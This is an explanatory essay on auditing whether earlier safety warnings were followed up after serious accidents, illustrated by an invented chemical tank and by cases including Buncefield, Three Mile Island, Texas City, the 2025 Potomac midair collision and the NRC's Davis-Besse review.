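# Checking after a serious accident whether earlier warnings were followed up

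## What is a follow-up audit?

A follow-up audit is a review, carried out after a serious accident, of how earlier warnings were handled. The auditors collect the signs of danger that reached someone in the organisation or its regulator. They check whether anyone recorded, analysed and acted on each one, and whether the person who marked it as dealt with had good reason to. Regulators, inspectors general (the watchdogs inside government departments) and companies all do this kind of work.

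Auditors usually have earlier warnings to examine. The US National Academy of Engineering observes in *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) that people commonly find missed signals and dismissed alerts after a catastrophe. Its examples include the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Concorde crash. But a large organisation with years of reports on file will probably have a warning about almost anything, so finding one proves little by itself. The auditor needs to trace the warning through the organisation to the point where it stopped.

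### One warning, stage by stage

In an invented example, a chemical plant has a solvent tank with a float that should set off an alarm when the liquid reaches 90 per cent of capacity. One night in March the level reaches 94 per cent, but the alarm doesn't sound. The operator happens to be looking at the gauge and stops the pump. In the morning a technician cleans the float, lifts it by hand, hears the alarm and writes "cleaned, working" in the defect log. In June the same thing happens on another shift, and a different technician makes the same entry. In September the alarm fails again while nobody is looking at the gauge, and the tank overflows.

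A warning from either of the first two failures could have prevented the third if it had passed through eight stages. The process can break down at any stage, and each breakdown leaves different evidence.

| Stage | What should happen at the plant | What an auditor finds if the chain breaks here |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | The operator sees the level pass 90 per cent in silence | Nothing in writing; only the stored level readings reveal a high level with no alarm |
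| Recorded | She enters the fault in the defect log | A line in a shift diary or a contractor's service sheet, and no log entry |
| Passed on | The supervisor sends it to an engineer who can take the tank out of use | A log entry with no sign that anyone with authority over the tank read it |
| Analysed | The engineer finds out why the float sticks | A symptom and a quick fix, then the same symptom again |
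| Decided on | The plant manager orders a different sensor and a lower fill limit until it arrives | A diagnosis with no decision, or minutes of one meeting after another |
| Acted on | A technician fits the sensor | A decision with a due date that keeps moving, and no work order |
| Verified | A second person raises the liquid level and hears the alarm | A finished item that rests on the technician's word alone |
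| Checked for effect | Six months later the engineer confirms that the alarm has sounded at every high level | Proof of the work and nothing after it, or the same fault some months on |

At the invented plant, the follow-up failed at the analysis stage. Both technicians dealt with the symptom, and neither asked why a float that worked in the morning had stuck at night. Their hand test could not replace that analysis, because a float will move freely just after someone has cleaned it.

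ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a set of guidelines from a European association of safety and reliability specialists, divides the same path into five steps: reporting, analysis, planning corrective actions, carrying them out and monitoring their effect. Its central point is that learning is "not effective unless every step is completed". For example, one warning before the Paddington train collision of 1999 got through only the early steps. A train company's manager asked the company in charge of the track to act on a series of trains that had run past red signals in the area. The track company replied to her and set up working groups, but the result, according to ESReDA, was "much discussion but little action".

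The earliest breaks in follow-up are the hardest to audit because they leave the fewest records. ESReDA lists reasons why people do not report: fear of blame, bonuses for low incident counts, too little time, and a sense that reports vanish into a "black hole". A short defect log can therefore mean that a plant is safe or that people there are not reporting defects.

Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, tried to put a number on how much gets lost along the way. They split the path into eleven steps, grouped in four stages, and asked safety professionals in the Netherlands how well their own organisations performed each one. Of 303 respondents, 65 per cent thought that their organisation investigated incidents well, 60 per cent that it planned its response well, 51 per cent that it carried out the plan well and 38 per cent that it evaluated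 the result well. Since each stage depends on the one before, the researchers multiplied the four:

0.65 × 0.60 × 0.51 × 0.38 ≈ 0.076

By this calculation, organisations use less than 10 per cent of what they could learn from their incidents. It is plausible that they miss much of it, but the figure is not very reliable. The percentages are based on respondents' opinions rather than counts of incidents, and multiplying them assumes that an organisation that investigates well is no more likely than any other to evaluate well. If the same organisations tend to do every step well, as many as 38 per cent of respondents could work for one that completes them all.

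In the survey, some 53 per cent of respondents said that their organisation had formal arrangements for evaluation, the last stage, but only 38 per cent thought it evaluated well. For an auditor, then, a written procedure is poor evidence that anyone followed it. Respondents also said that evaluators often checked only whether someone had carried out the remedy. In case studies of three companies, Drupsteen and colleagues found no example of anyone evaluating whether an action had prevented later incidents.

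### A real tank

The invented tank resembles a real one, Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. Petrol overflowed from it in the early hours of 11 December 2005. The vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. The tank had a gauge that fed alarms in the control room, and a separate high-level switch that should have stopped the filling automatically. That night the gauge stuck and the switch did not work.

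The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by the two British agencies that jointly regulated such sites, records that the gauge had stuck 14 times in roughly three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and sometimes called in the maintenance contractor. Nobody properly identified the cause. According to *The Buncefield Incident* (2013), a later article in an engineering journal, the gauge was working when the contractor's engineer left, so he appeared to have solved the problem, but it kept sticking after each visit.

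The process had also failed earlier, when the faults should have been recorded. The depot had an electronic defect log, but supervisors did not use it consistently, especially when a quick fix had cleared the symptom. The 14 failures were missing from it, and the Operations Manager did not know how often the gauge was failing. Anyone relying on the defect log alone would have missed the pattern. *The Buncefield Incident* explains that investigators had to piece the history together from shift logs, the contractor's service reports and the gauge's own stored data.

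Another warning at the depot failed at a later stage, after it had reached the operator in writing. In 2004 independent auditors commented that people managing contractors should be competent to do so, with greater competence for riskier contracts. This was directly relevant to the firm that maintained the gauge. The Competent Authority found that the operator appeared to have done "little if anything" in response.

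### The basic terms

A *warning* is any earlier sign of a danger that reached someone in the organisation or its regulator: an event, an alarm, a report, a complaint, an audit finding or a recommendation. The sign need not have been clear at the time. At Buncefield, the stuck gauge was a warning, and so was a supervisor's request for a back-up high-level switch, made because the gauging system was becoming unreliable.

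The term *precursor* is narrower and means an earlier event that shares part of the later accident's causal path. The stuck gauge is a precursor, but the auditors' comment about contractors is not. Specialists define the term differently, sometimes within one book. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) confines precursors to events in the accident chain, while the committee's summary in the same volume also includes conditions and sequences. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts only events above a set level of severity. The narrow sense is more useful for an audit because an event has a date and auditors can ask whether anyone followed it up.

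A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The National Academy of Engineering describes it as an almost complete progression towards an accident, with one event missing. The March night at the invented plant was a near miss because the tank would have overflowed if the operator had looked away. Many precursors are not near misses. For example, if the alarm fails a test while the tank is half empty, the plant has lost a safeguard but nobody is in danger that day.

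A *corrective action* is a specific change that an organisation commits to making in response to a warning. A *recommendation* is a change that an outside body asks for, which the recipient may accept or decline. ESReDA cites Cedergren's 2013 study of the Swedish railways, in which almost one in five of the accident investigation board's recommendations led to no corrective action. His interviewees mostly said that these recommendations asked for something outside the recipient's remit or were too vague to act on. An auditor should count a refusal as follow-up if the recipient recorded a sound reason for it, but should not count a failure to answer.

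*Closure* is the recorded decision that a warning, recommendation or corrective action needs nothing more. People can make it at any stage, including far too early. "Cleaned, working", for example, was a closure made before anyone had analysed the fault.

Two kinds of check can support a closure. *Verification* is a check that someone carried out the corrective action, using evidence other than the responsible person's word. An *effectiveness review* is a later check that the action still works and has reduced the danger. The high-level switch on Tank 912 at Buncefield shows why verification cannot replace an effectiveness review. People at the site knew by early April 2004 that the switch was not working, and it was replaced on 1 July. A photograph of the new switch would have verified the action. But the switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, and the installers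 left the padlock off because they thought it was an anti-tamper device. Without it, the lever could stay or fall into a position that disabled the switch after a periodic test. The switch was not working on the night of the overflow, even though the depot had carried out the corrective action.

### Investigation, tracking and audit

People easily confuse a follow-up audit with two more familiar activities, one of which is accident investigation. An investigator looks for the causes of an accident. At the invented plant, these were a sticking float and a pump that kept running while nobody watched the gauge, and a badly chosen sensor may have been an underlying cause. The investigator would use the March and June failures as evidence about the float, but might never consider a complaint about the same tank if it had nothing to do with the September overflow.

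RoSPA's *Learning how to learn from accidents* (2015), guidance from a British safety charity, treats investigation as a way to prevent accidents from recurring and to improve an organisation's overall risk management. It notes that even reasonably good investigations can end in "failure to track closure" on their recommendations. The warnings an auditor has to trace after an accident therefore include the recommendations of earlier investigations.

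Routine tracking helps the people who run the plant from week to week. Someone keeps a list of open actions, each with an owner and a due date, and reports how many are late. In August the list at the invented plant has nothing on it about the alarm, because the technicians closed both faults within a day, so both look like successes. A list of open items leaves out the ones that somebody closed wrongly and the ones that nobody entered. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety guide *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations* (2018) treats tracking as only one part of managing corrective actions, alongside approval, implementation and evaluation of their effectiveness. It also advises managers to keep the records retrievable, for the life of the installation if necessary. Without those records, a later audit would have little evidence to examine.

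The follow-up auditor examines the two closed entries. The auditor asks who decided that the alarm needed nothing more, and on what evidence. The auditor also asks whether the second technician knew about the first failure and, if not, why not. These questions concern how people handled information, and they can be asked and answered even when the physical cause of the accident is beyond dispute. In practice, a follow-up audit can overlap with the investigation of the cause. The Buncefield investigators traced the history of the gauge and what happened to the 2004 audit comment while they were establishing the cause, and that part of their report is effectively a follow-up audit.

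### Who carries one out

The operator can carry out the audit itself. Its staff know where the records are and can read the abbreviations, but they are also judging their own colleagues. According to ESReDA, some organisations take a poor verdict on a corrective action as criticism of the manager who approved it. RoSPA warns that lawyers may advise a company to claim legal privilege over parts of its internal investigation so that it need not reveal them to the authorities.

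A regulator is more detached and can compare sites, but it may itself have failed to follow up a warning. Regulators receive incident reports, inspect sites and judge whether an operator's response is good enough, so a warning may have passed through their own offices. The IAEA guide has a separate chapter for regulators, with headings for reporting, screening, investigation, trending and corrective actions, much like the chapter for operators.

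In the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded and wrecked several buildings. Most plants in the United States and Europe had for years used units that turn hydrogen back into water before it can explode. ESReDA attributes the lack of these units at Fukushima to both the operator, TEPCO, and the Japanese regulator, and counts it as a failure to learn from others. If the regulator had audited only TEPCO's files, it would have left out its own part in that failure.

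An independent body, such as a commission of inquiry or a permanent safety board, avoids a conflict of interest if it made none of the decisions under review. But it starts out knowing the least about the plant, and it depends on the law or the organisation's goodwill for access to the records.

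## How have investigators shown that a known danger was left alone?

Outside investigators have often overcome that lack of local knowledge. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 and the midair collision near Washington in 2025, they found that people had described the danger beforehand, and they found where the response had stopped. That point was different in each case, and investigators needed different records to identify it.

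### Three Mile Island: a lesson not passed on

Early on 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it for over two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water, but the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They were going by the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure, and feared the whole system was about to fill up. In fact the reactor was losing water, and for long periods there was too little to cover the core, which was severely damaged.

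The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), often called the Kemeny Commission, found that even with the valve stuck open, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone. The commission therefore had to explain why the operators didn't know to do that.

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's, Babcock & Wilcox. (The corrosion found at Davis-Besse in 2002 is a separate event.) As at Three Mile Island, the level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. They were luckier, because the plant was running at only 9 per cent of its power and a second valve stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. The event was therefore a precursor even in the narrow sense.

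Both Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, investigated the earlier event. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this kind of error. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote an internal memorandum urging that operators get clear instructions. According to a company memorandum, the same event at full power would have made an uncovered core "quite possible, perhaps probable". An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power utility, independently analysed how the level could rise while pressure fell. Babcock & Wilcox received that analysis in April 1978 and took nine months to reply. Neither the company nor the NRC told the utilities what operators should do.

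The dated memoranda prove what the manufacturer knew and when, but not that the lesson failed to reach the control rooms, because a company can also pass on a warning by telephone or in a training course. The President's Commission therefore had to check what had reached the plant as well. Its staff took more than 150 formal depositions and examined the plant's procedures and training. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not explain that the reactor would go on losing coolant until someone closed the second valve. The manufacturer's training simulator could not reproduce the conditions that the operators later faced. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and the company had neither told its customers about these failures nor stressed them in its own courses.

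Even if the manufacturer had sent a notice, the plant's weak system for handling such reports might have delayed it. Analysts without a nuclear background screened the reports of events elsewhere, and forwarding a report to the right person sometimes took months. The training department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. The inquiry's claim that the engineer's warning "could have prevented" the accident, if heeded, is therefore about as strong as the evidence allows.

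Three Mile Island also had its own warning about a year before the accident, when the relief valve stuck open. The plant responded by fitting an indicator light in the control room, but the light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, not whether it had closed. On the day of the accident, the operators relied on the light and believed the valve was shut. Like the unlocked switch at Buncefield, the light would have passed verification but should have failed an effectiveness review.

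The inquiry described the general problem as a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied important safety issues but did not resolve them or tell those who most needed to know. Closure in this sense requires more than a recorded decision, so an auditor who reads "closed" in a file has to find out whether anyone resolved the issue.

### Texas City: accepted actions not done

People inside BP knew of both the hazard and the remedy at its refinery in Texas City, Texas. On 23 March 2005 workers were restarting a distillation tower after maintenance and overfilled it. The level instrument gave a misleading reading, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid passed through the relief valves into a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching such releases, and then shot out of the drum's stack, which opened straight to the air. The vapour caught fire and exploded, killing 15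 people in and around nearby work trailers and injuring 180.

In *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents, documented eight serious incidents at that drum between 1994 and 2004. In six of them a cloud of flammable vapour formed at or near ground level, and in two there was a fire. A flare, which burns off escaping vapour at a height, would have been safer.

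The refinery's owners had in effect already accepted that remedy. Amoco, which ran the site before merging with BP, had a safety standard that called for replacing stacks of this kind with equipment such as a flare whenever it made major modifications, and BP later had one too. But in 1997 Amoco replaced the drum and stack with similar equipment and did not connect it to a flare. In 2002 BP engineers proposed making the connection, but the company chose a cheaper option. The federal workplace safety regulator had also missed a chance to act. It cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe in 1992 but withdrew the citation as part of a settlement.

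An investigator can prove this kind of failure largely from the company's own papers, by comparing the standard it had committed itself to with the record of what it built in the 1997 project. The company had already written down its view of open stacks, so nobody has to guess what a sensible manager should have foreseen. The Chemical Safety Board found a smaller case of the same failure on the day of the accident. Workers had reported faults in the tower's level indicator, its sight glass and a pressure control valve before the start-up, but the start-up went ahead without repairs.

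A second inquiry examined whether such lapses were typical of BP. The company set up a panel under former Secretary of State James Baker, which reported in 2007 on all five of BP's US refineries. The Baker Panel found that BP had sometimes failed to deal promptly with problems identified by hazard assessments, audits, inspections and incident investigations, or to track them to completion. It also found the same problems in successive audits, which suggested that the underlying causes were still there. A repeated finding casts doubt on whether the problem was fixed the first time, even if the tracking system lists it as closed. But the panel did not investigate the explosion, and a company-wide habit of late actions doesn't show that any particular late action caused it, though the history of the drum comes much closer to showing that.

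### Reagan National: data not analysed and a proposal not adopted

At 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates US aviation accidents, spent a year on the case. Its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), begins its list of safety issues with the design of the helicopter routes around the airport. The Board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, gave the report's full analysis to a congressional committee in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

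The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path down the east bank of the river with a ceiling of 200 feet near the airport. The jet was descending across the river towards runway 33. A helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to that runway, or less if it strayed towards the middle of the river. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which draws the routes and runs air traffic control, had not designed them to keep helicopters and planes apart. Controllers relied on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and agrees to avoid it. That night the helicopter's crew probably mistook one of several other airliners for the one they had to avoid. Their altimeters probably also read about 100 feet low, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

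#### The counts

Several databases already contained years of close encounters between helicopters and airplanes around the airport. Homendy gives these figures:

| Source of the data | What the investigators counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar tracks | Encounters within 1,000 feet between airplanes and helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 |
| Radar tracks | The same, within 500 feet | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |
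| The FAA's automated risk-detection system | Airplanes and helicopters within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | About 390 a month |
| Airliners' collision-avoidance equipment | Alerts instructing pilots to manoeuvre, within 10 nautical miles of the airport | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85, or about 18 a year |

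The monthly averages given for the two radar counts, 65.6 and 5.6, fit about 62 months of data, but the stated period covers 86. Over all 86 months, the averages would be about 47 and 4. The difference hardly weakens the case that close encounters were routine, but it would matter to anyone comparing this airport with another.

The counts also measure different things, and a helicopter passing within a nautical mile of an airliner is not necessarily a near miss. Visual separation, in which a pilot or controller keeps aircraft apart by eye, sets no minimum distance. Without visual separation, the rules for this airspace would have required 1.5 miles sideways or 500 feet vertically, so most of the 390 monthly encounters presumably depended on it.

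The figures also cover more than runway 33. Only 5 to 7 per cent of arrivals from the south used that runway in the year before the accident, and some Army pilots said that while flying Route 4 they had never met an airplane landing there. The radar encounters clustered around the collision site, but also north and south of the airport. The total of 4,067 is good evidence of a general danger of collision, but weaker evidence that anyone should have picked out this one crossing.

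#### Who had the data

The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs the control towers, had access to most of these sources. According to Homendy, it had not used the radar data to track close encounters before the accident. Its automated system did flag events for people to review, and generated 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, a few months after the collision. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls over the same years. The reviewers had mostly looked at whether someone had broken a rule, and at this airport two aircraft could come very close without anyone breaking one.

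Someone had reviewed each of those reports, so an auditor who checked only for a completed review would have found nothing wrong. The reviewers had checked whether the rules were followed, but the danger was how often legal encounters were happening.

After the accident, the FAA used the same kinds of data to search for conflicts at other airports with helicopter routes, so it could probably have done the analysis earlier. FAA officials acknowledged at the NTSB's hearing that they had missed the signs. Other organisations had less data. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet for American, reviewed its own pilots' reports but had no access to the radar counts. The Army did not take part in the FAA's main programme for sharing safety data.

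#### The Route 4 proposal

The controllers in the tower could see the problem without the databases. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet had a near miss in the same area. *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026), an article from the Eno Center for Transportation, a transport policy institute, describes what appears to be the same event. An airplane came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abandon its landing. According to the article, this led to a helicopter working group being set up at the tower. Homendy says only that the 2013 event prompted the group's first proposal about Route 4.

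The accounts agree that the group asked the FAA to move or eliminate the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport because the route ran too close to the paths of arriving and departing airplanes. Over the following years, the group made further recommendations to move the route. The FAA did not adopt them, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation from higher management.

The group did get an answer to a more modest request, which was that the FAA mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart so that pilots and controllers would take extra care there. The tower had used safety reports to identify such places, including one where the collision later happened. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots concern movement on the ground and are not part of the specification for this kind of chart. This reason concerned only chart design, and the danger that the controllers had described remained.

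Missing documents were also evidence in the NTSB's investigation. An FAA order required the agency to review its helicopter charts every year, and a review would have been an obvious occasion to consider Route 4. The FAA could produce no record of a review for the Washington chart. Because missing records do not prove that nobody did the work, the NTSB concluded only that it had found "no evidence" that the reviews were taking place. The FAA also repeatedly failed to provide information that investigators had requested, or provided it incompletely. Some staff feared retaliation, and one air traffic safety specialist would not talk until her retirement was final. Much of what happened to the proposals is therefore known only from what witnesses remembered.

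Warnings about matters other than Route 4 also brought no change. In 2023 staff at the regional radar centre, which feeds arriving flights to the tower, asked for a lower limit on the number of arrivals. Their manager later told investigators that the request did not go to higher levels because it was "too political". Inspectors visiting the tower had noted helicopters flying close to arriving airplanes when neither pilot had received a traffic advisory. The NTSB had long asked the FAA to require equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA replied that it would not add such a requirement for the time being. According to the NTSB's simulation, a version of that equipment with spoken warnings would have first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact, compared with about 20 seconds for the alert they received.

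Controllers had raised concerns, and helicopter operators had also made recommendations about known areas of conflict. The FAA had not acted on either, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), a summary of the findings.

#### The Army's missing data

The Army's failure came at an earlier stage, because it had hardly any warnings to follow up. It ran no flight-data monitoring programme for its helicopters, so nobody routinely collected their recorder data and checked it for deviations. Such a programme would have had plenty to find. Tracking data for January 2024 to January 2025 shows that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4, which includes the collision site, went above the permitted altitude at some point. The data does not separate Army flights from the rest, but military users accounted for about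 79 per cent of the helicopter tracks.

Homendy says that the Army brigade's pilots also filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the accident. One likely reason is that they often didn't know a close encounter had happened. When an airliner's equipment reacts to a helicopter that lacks the same equipment, only the airliner's crew gets the alert, and the FAA had no established process for telling the helicopter's operator afterwards. One operator that learned it had been involved in such events changed its procedures.

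The warnings about Route 4 never reached the Army, so it did not ignore them, but it had received advice about the kind of monitoring that would have produced them. In 2020 a national commission on military aviation safety said the data would be valuable if all the services made full use of flight-data and reporting programmes. At the NTSB's hearing, an Army official said that the requirement for flight-data monitoring had come without funding. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had only one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety.

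#### The probable cause

The failure to follow up warnings is part of the official cause of the accident. The NTSB's investigation page, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, lists the FAA's "placement of a helicopter route in close proximity to a runway approach path", its "failure to regularly review and evaluate helicopter routes and available data", and its "failure to act on recommendations to mitigate the risk of a midair collision" near the airport. It also lists the air traffic system's "overreliance on visual separation" to keep traffic moving.

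The NTSB also named other causes. The helicopter's crew did not keep effective visual separation, the tower team lost track of the situation under a heavy workload, and the Army had not made sure that its pilots understood the errors in their altimeters. Contributing factors included the Army's incomplete safety management system and the FAA's failure to carry out earlier NTSB recommendations. The decision about Route 4 was still important, because if the FAA had moved the route away from the approach path, the crew's mistake about which airliner to avoid would probably not have put them in this airliner's path.

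#### What changed afterwards

The FAA restricted helicopter traffic around the airport immediately after the accident. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation to close part of Route 4 whenever runway 33 was in use in either direction. Three days later the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts, which the NTSB judged went further than its recommendation.

The controllers' proposal had led to no change for over a decade, but the FAA did much the same thing within 44 days of the collision, which shows that it had the power to act. The change could still have caused problems in 2013, because police and medical helicopters also use the route, and the NTSB considered it critical for them to have an alternative. The NTSB called for one in a second urgent recommendation, and in late March 2025 the FAA committed to developing it. Those problems could have been weighed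 in a recorded answer to the controllers.

In October 2025 the FAA also began limited use of a system for spacing out arrivals that had stood unused at the radar centre for at least ten years. In January 2026 the FAA published an interim rule restricting the use of the crossing runway while helicopters are in the area, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. That same month it told the NTSB informally that it had analysed helicopter operations around the airport in depth and changed the chart again. The NTSB had not received the analysis when it completed its report, so it could not verify the FAA's work.

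The NTSB adopted 50 new recommendations on 27 January 2026. As the NTSB lists them, 33 went to the FAA, eight to the Army, five to a military aviation policy board, two to the Department of Transportation, and one each to that department's inspector general and a technical standards body. None of them is binding. Several would repair the breaks that the investigation had found:

- The FAA should make sure that the annual chart reviews take place, and should assess the remaining helicopter routes near the airport and send the NTSB the results.
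- It should define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them, and it should tell operators promptly when their aircraft have been involved in one.
- The Army should set up flight-data monitoring for its helicopters.
- The inspector general should audit how the Air Traffic Organization manages safety and shares data at all its facilities.

The FAA's own order already required the recommended chart reviews, so a promise to do them would add little. A series of dated reviews, with a decision on each conflict found, would be better evidence of compliance.

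### Comparing the evidence

The four breaks require different kinds of proof. To show that a lesson was not passed on, investigators of Three Mile Island needed both the manufacturer's memoranda and the procedures and training that the operators had received. With only one of these, they could not have told whether the warning had been lost or had arrived and made no difference. At Texas City, the company's own standard and its construction history were enough to show that it had not done what it had undertaken to do, so investigators hardly needed to rely on anyone's memory.

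Data that nobody analysed is harder to judge. The NTSB had to make the counts itself after the collision and choose which distances to count as close. A different choice would give a much larger or smaller number. Hindsight may also make the spot easier to see in the data, because investigators already know where the two aircraft met. The controllers' proposal is less affected by hindsight because they named the place and the remedy years earlier. It is the strongest evidence in the Reagan National case that people inside the FAA knew of the danger, even though far fewer records survive of the agency's response than of the flights.

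## What happened when regulators checked their own earlier lessons?

Sometimes an agency draws lessons from an accident and promises changes, but a second failure years later raises the suspicion that the changes did not last. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, had to examine its own follow-up after severe corrosion was found at an Ohio nuclear plant in 2002. NASA, which flies spacecraft rather than regulating them, faced a similar examination after it lost a second space shuttle in 2003.

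### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

The Ohio plant was Davis-Besse, also the site of the 1977 event that foreshadowed Three Mile Island. This time the problem was in the reactor vessel head, a thick steel lid on the reactor with metal nozzles passing through it. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If water leaks through a cracked nozzle, it turns to steam and leaves behind the acid, which can rapidly corrode the steel under some conditions.

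In March 2002, staff of the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, were repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped to one side. They found a cavity beside it of 20 to 30 square inches, about the area of a postcard. The acid had gone through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the coolant. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure, but it held.

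The NRC appointed a task force to find out how its own oversight had missed the corrosion of the reactor lid at Davis-Besse. The *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, completed in September 2002, concluded that the event had been preventable. Plants had reported damage from leaking coolant for more than 30 years. In 1993 the NRC and the industry had considered the same danger, a leaking nozzle corroding the lid, and judged it unlikely because they expected somebody to notice the leak first.

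But tests indicated that a leak too small for the plant's instruments to measure could corrode steel at about 4 inches a year. At that rate, the acid would get through the 6.63-inch lid in about 20 months. The lid was last cleaned in April 2000, nearly 22 months before the February 2002 shutdown that led to the discovery. Some NRC staff knew of the tests, but many did not.

FirstEnergy's staff newsletter announced that workers had successfully cleaned the lid in April 2000, and an internal quality audit reached the same conclusion. But a videotape of the work showed significant deposits of boric acid still in place. Some managers and engineers knew at the time that the deposits remained, yet a year later the company prepared slides for an NRC commissioner stating that it had cleaned and inspected the lid. Anyone who compared the audit with the tape would have had reason to reopen the matter.

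The NRC had also neglected several of its own checks. Under its handbook, the project managers who dealt with each plant from headquarters were supposed to stay in the post for three to five years and visit the plant at least once a quarter. Nine people held the Davis-Besse post between 1990 and 2001. Until shortly before the review, none of the three appointed since 1999 had been to the plant. Project managers were also supposed to audit how plants kept their promises to the NRC, but those the task force contacted did not know about the requirement.

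The NRC also documented an important decision poorly. In 2001, after another plant found serious cracks, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then allowed it to run until 16 February. Their letter did not include their analysis, so the task force had to interview them to learn that they had considered whether a nozzle might fail, but not whether a leak might be corroding the lid.

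### Appendix F and the 2004 review

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* made 51 recommendations, and a panel of senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the task force's overview page. The recommendations covered nozzle cracking, the use of experience from other plants, the NRC's inspections and project management, and the detection of coolant leaks.

In Appendix F of its report, the task force compared its findings with those of earlier NRC lessons-learned reviews and found that several had described similar problems. The NRC might have ignored those reviews, or it might have acted on them without success, or the problems might have come back for some other reason. The task force therefore recommended a review of what the agency had done in response.

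In their report for the NRC (2002), the senior managers agreed that this review should cover the issues in Appendix F's comparison table. The table was a sensible place to look for lapses but a poor basis for estimating how common they were, because the task force had listed issues that resembled the failures at Davis-Besse. It would probably contain more lapses than a random selection of old recommendations.

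The Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, the part of the NRC that oversees power plants, set up a second task force to determine whether the NRC had adequately carried out the earlier recommendations and, where it had not, why. The task force finished in August 2004, and the NRC released *Effectiveness Review of Lessons Learned Task Force Reports, Main Report* to the public in 2005.

The earlier reviewers had done their part. As Dyer and Paperiello (2004), in *Semiannual Report*, a progress memo by two NRC office directors, put it, the earlier task forces had "conducted thorough reviews", but the NRC had not always carried out their recommendations effectively. At the NRC's *Briefing on Institutionalization and Integration of Agency Lessons Learned* (2006), Loren Plisco, who led the team that later designed a remedy, listed the ways in which this had happened:

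- Staff made a change, and someone later undid it.
- They carried out only part of the change.
- They made a change that did not fully deal with the original problem.
- They responded to a recommendation without doing anything measurable.
- They closed an item before finishing the work.
- They kept moving the due date.

A careful check on the day of closure could have caught most of these failures, but not a change that someone later undid. Plisco said that corrective actions that worked at first had not always remained effective.

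The second task force identified four root causes. The NRC had no corrective action programme of its own, although it reviewed and commented on the programmes that plants ran. It had no central system for tracking actions. Its offices had lax standards for closing items. And nobody was required to check later whether a change still worked.

Plisco gave an example of poor tracking. If a report contained 20 recommendations, the agency's executive director might send them all to an office as a single action. Five years later, anyone checking on a particular recommendation would find only that one entry. Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield described the result at the NRC's *Briefing on Status of Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Recommendations* (2004), saying that the agency had implemented some lessons from earlier events and forgotten others, and that some of the reports had sat unused on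 shelves.

This is good evidence that the NRC's follow-up was weak, but it does not give a failure rate. The NRC's *Lessons-Learned Program* (2006), the directive that set up the remedy, records only that "some" earlier corrective actions had not been effective. The same office had been responsible for much of the work under review, so the reviewers were judging their own colleagues.

### Closing the new recommendations

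The NRC now had to avoid repeating these failures with the 49 Davis-Besse recommendations it had accepted. By February 2004 it had completed 16 of them. After the chairman asked staff to finish by May 2005, the total rose to 31 by August and 40 by December.

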